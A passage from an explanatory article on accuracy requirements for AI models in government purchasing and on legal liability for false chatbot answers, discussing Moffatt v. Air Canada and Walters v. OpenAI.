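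The last requirement is good because it gives developers a reason to reward "I don't know", which most benchmarks do not. But the memo sets no error rate and names no set of reference answers. It relies mainly on vendor documents and a way for users to report bad outputs. The agency that buys the model therefore judges whether it is truthful enough. If the agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to comply, the order allows the vendor to be charged the cost of removing the model.

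A buyer is entitled to specify what it wants, and the memo does not stop companies from selling other models to other customers, so it is much narrower than the Chinese measures. But both let government officials judge disputed claims. That matters little for a drug dose, which a pharmacist can look up, but much more for a question about recent history, where officials may have a political interest in one answer. A published test set would at least let outsiders see which answers an agency treated as true.

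### Liability for a false answer

A company can also be liable for a false output even when no accuracy standard applies. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

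In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The airline had argued it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was right and another wrong. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

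The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The ruling did not consider the chatbot's average accuracy. Evidence of careful testing might have helped the airline show reasonable care, but the answer in this case would have been false even if the chatbot rarely made errors.

By contrast, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case in the US state of Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The court ruled against Walters on several grounds. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, he soon established that the claim was false, and he never published it. Walters had suffered no damages, and the court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

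Both decisions came from low-level bodies that other courts need not follow, and they concern different legal claims. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while the journalist did not believe it and nobody lost anything. OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia, although Europe's data protection authorities had said that warnings do not release a company from its duty to keep personal data accurate. A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would have relied on it, as Moffatt did, and the patient could be seriously hurt. A general warning on the screen would probably protect the hospital less than OpenAI's warnings protected OpenAI.
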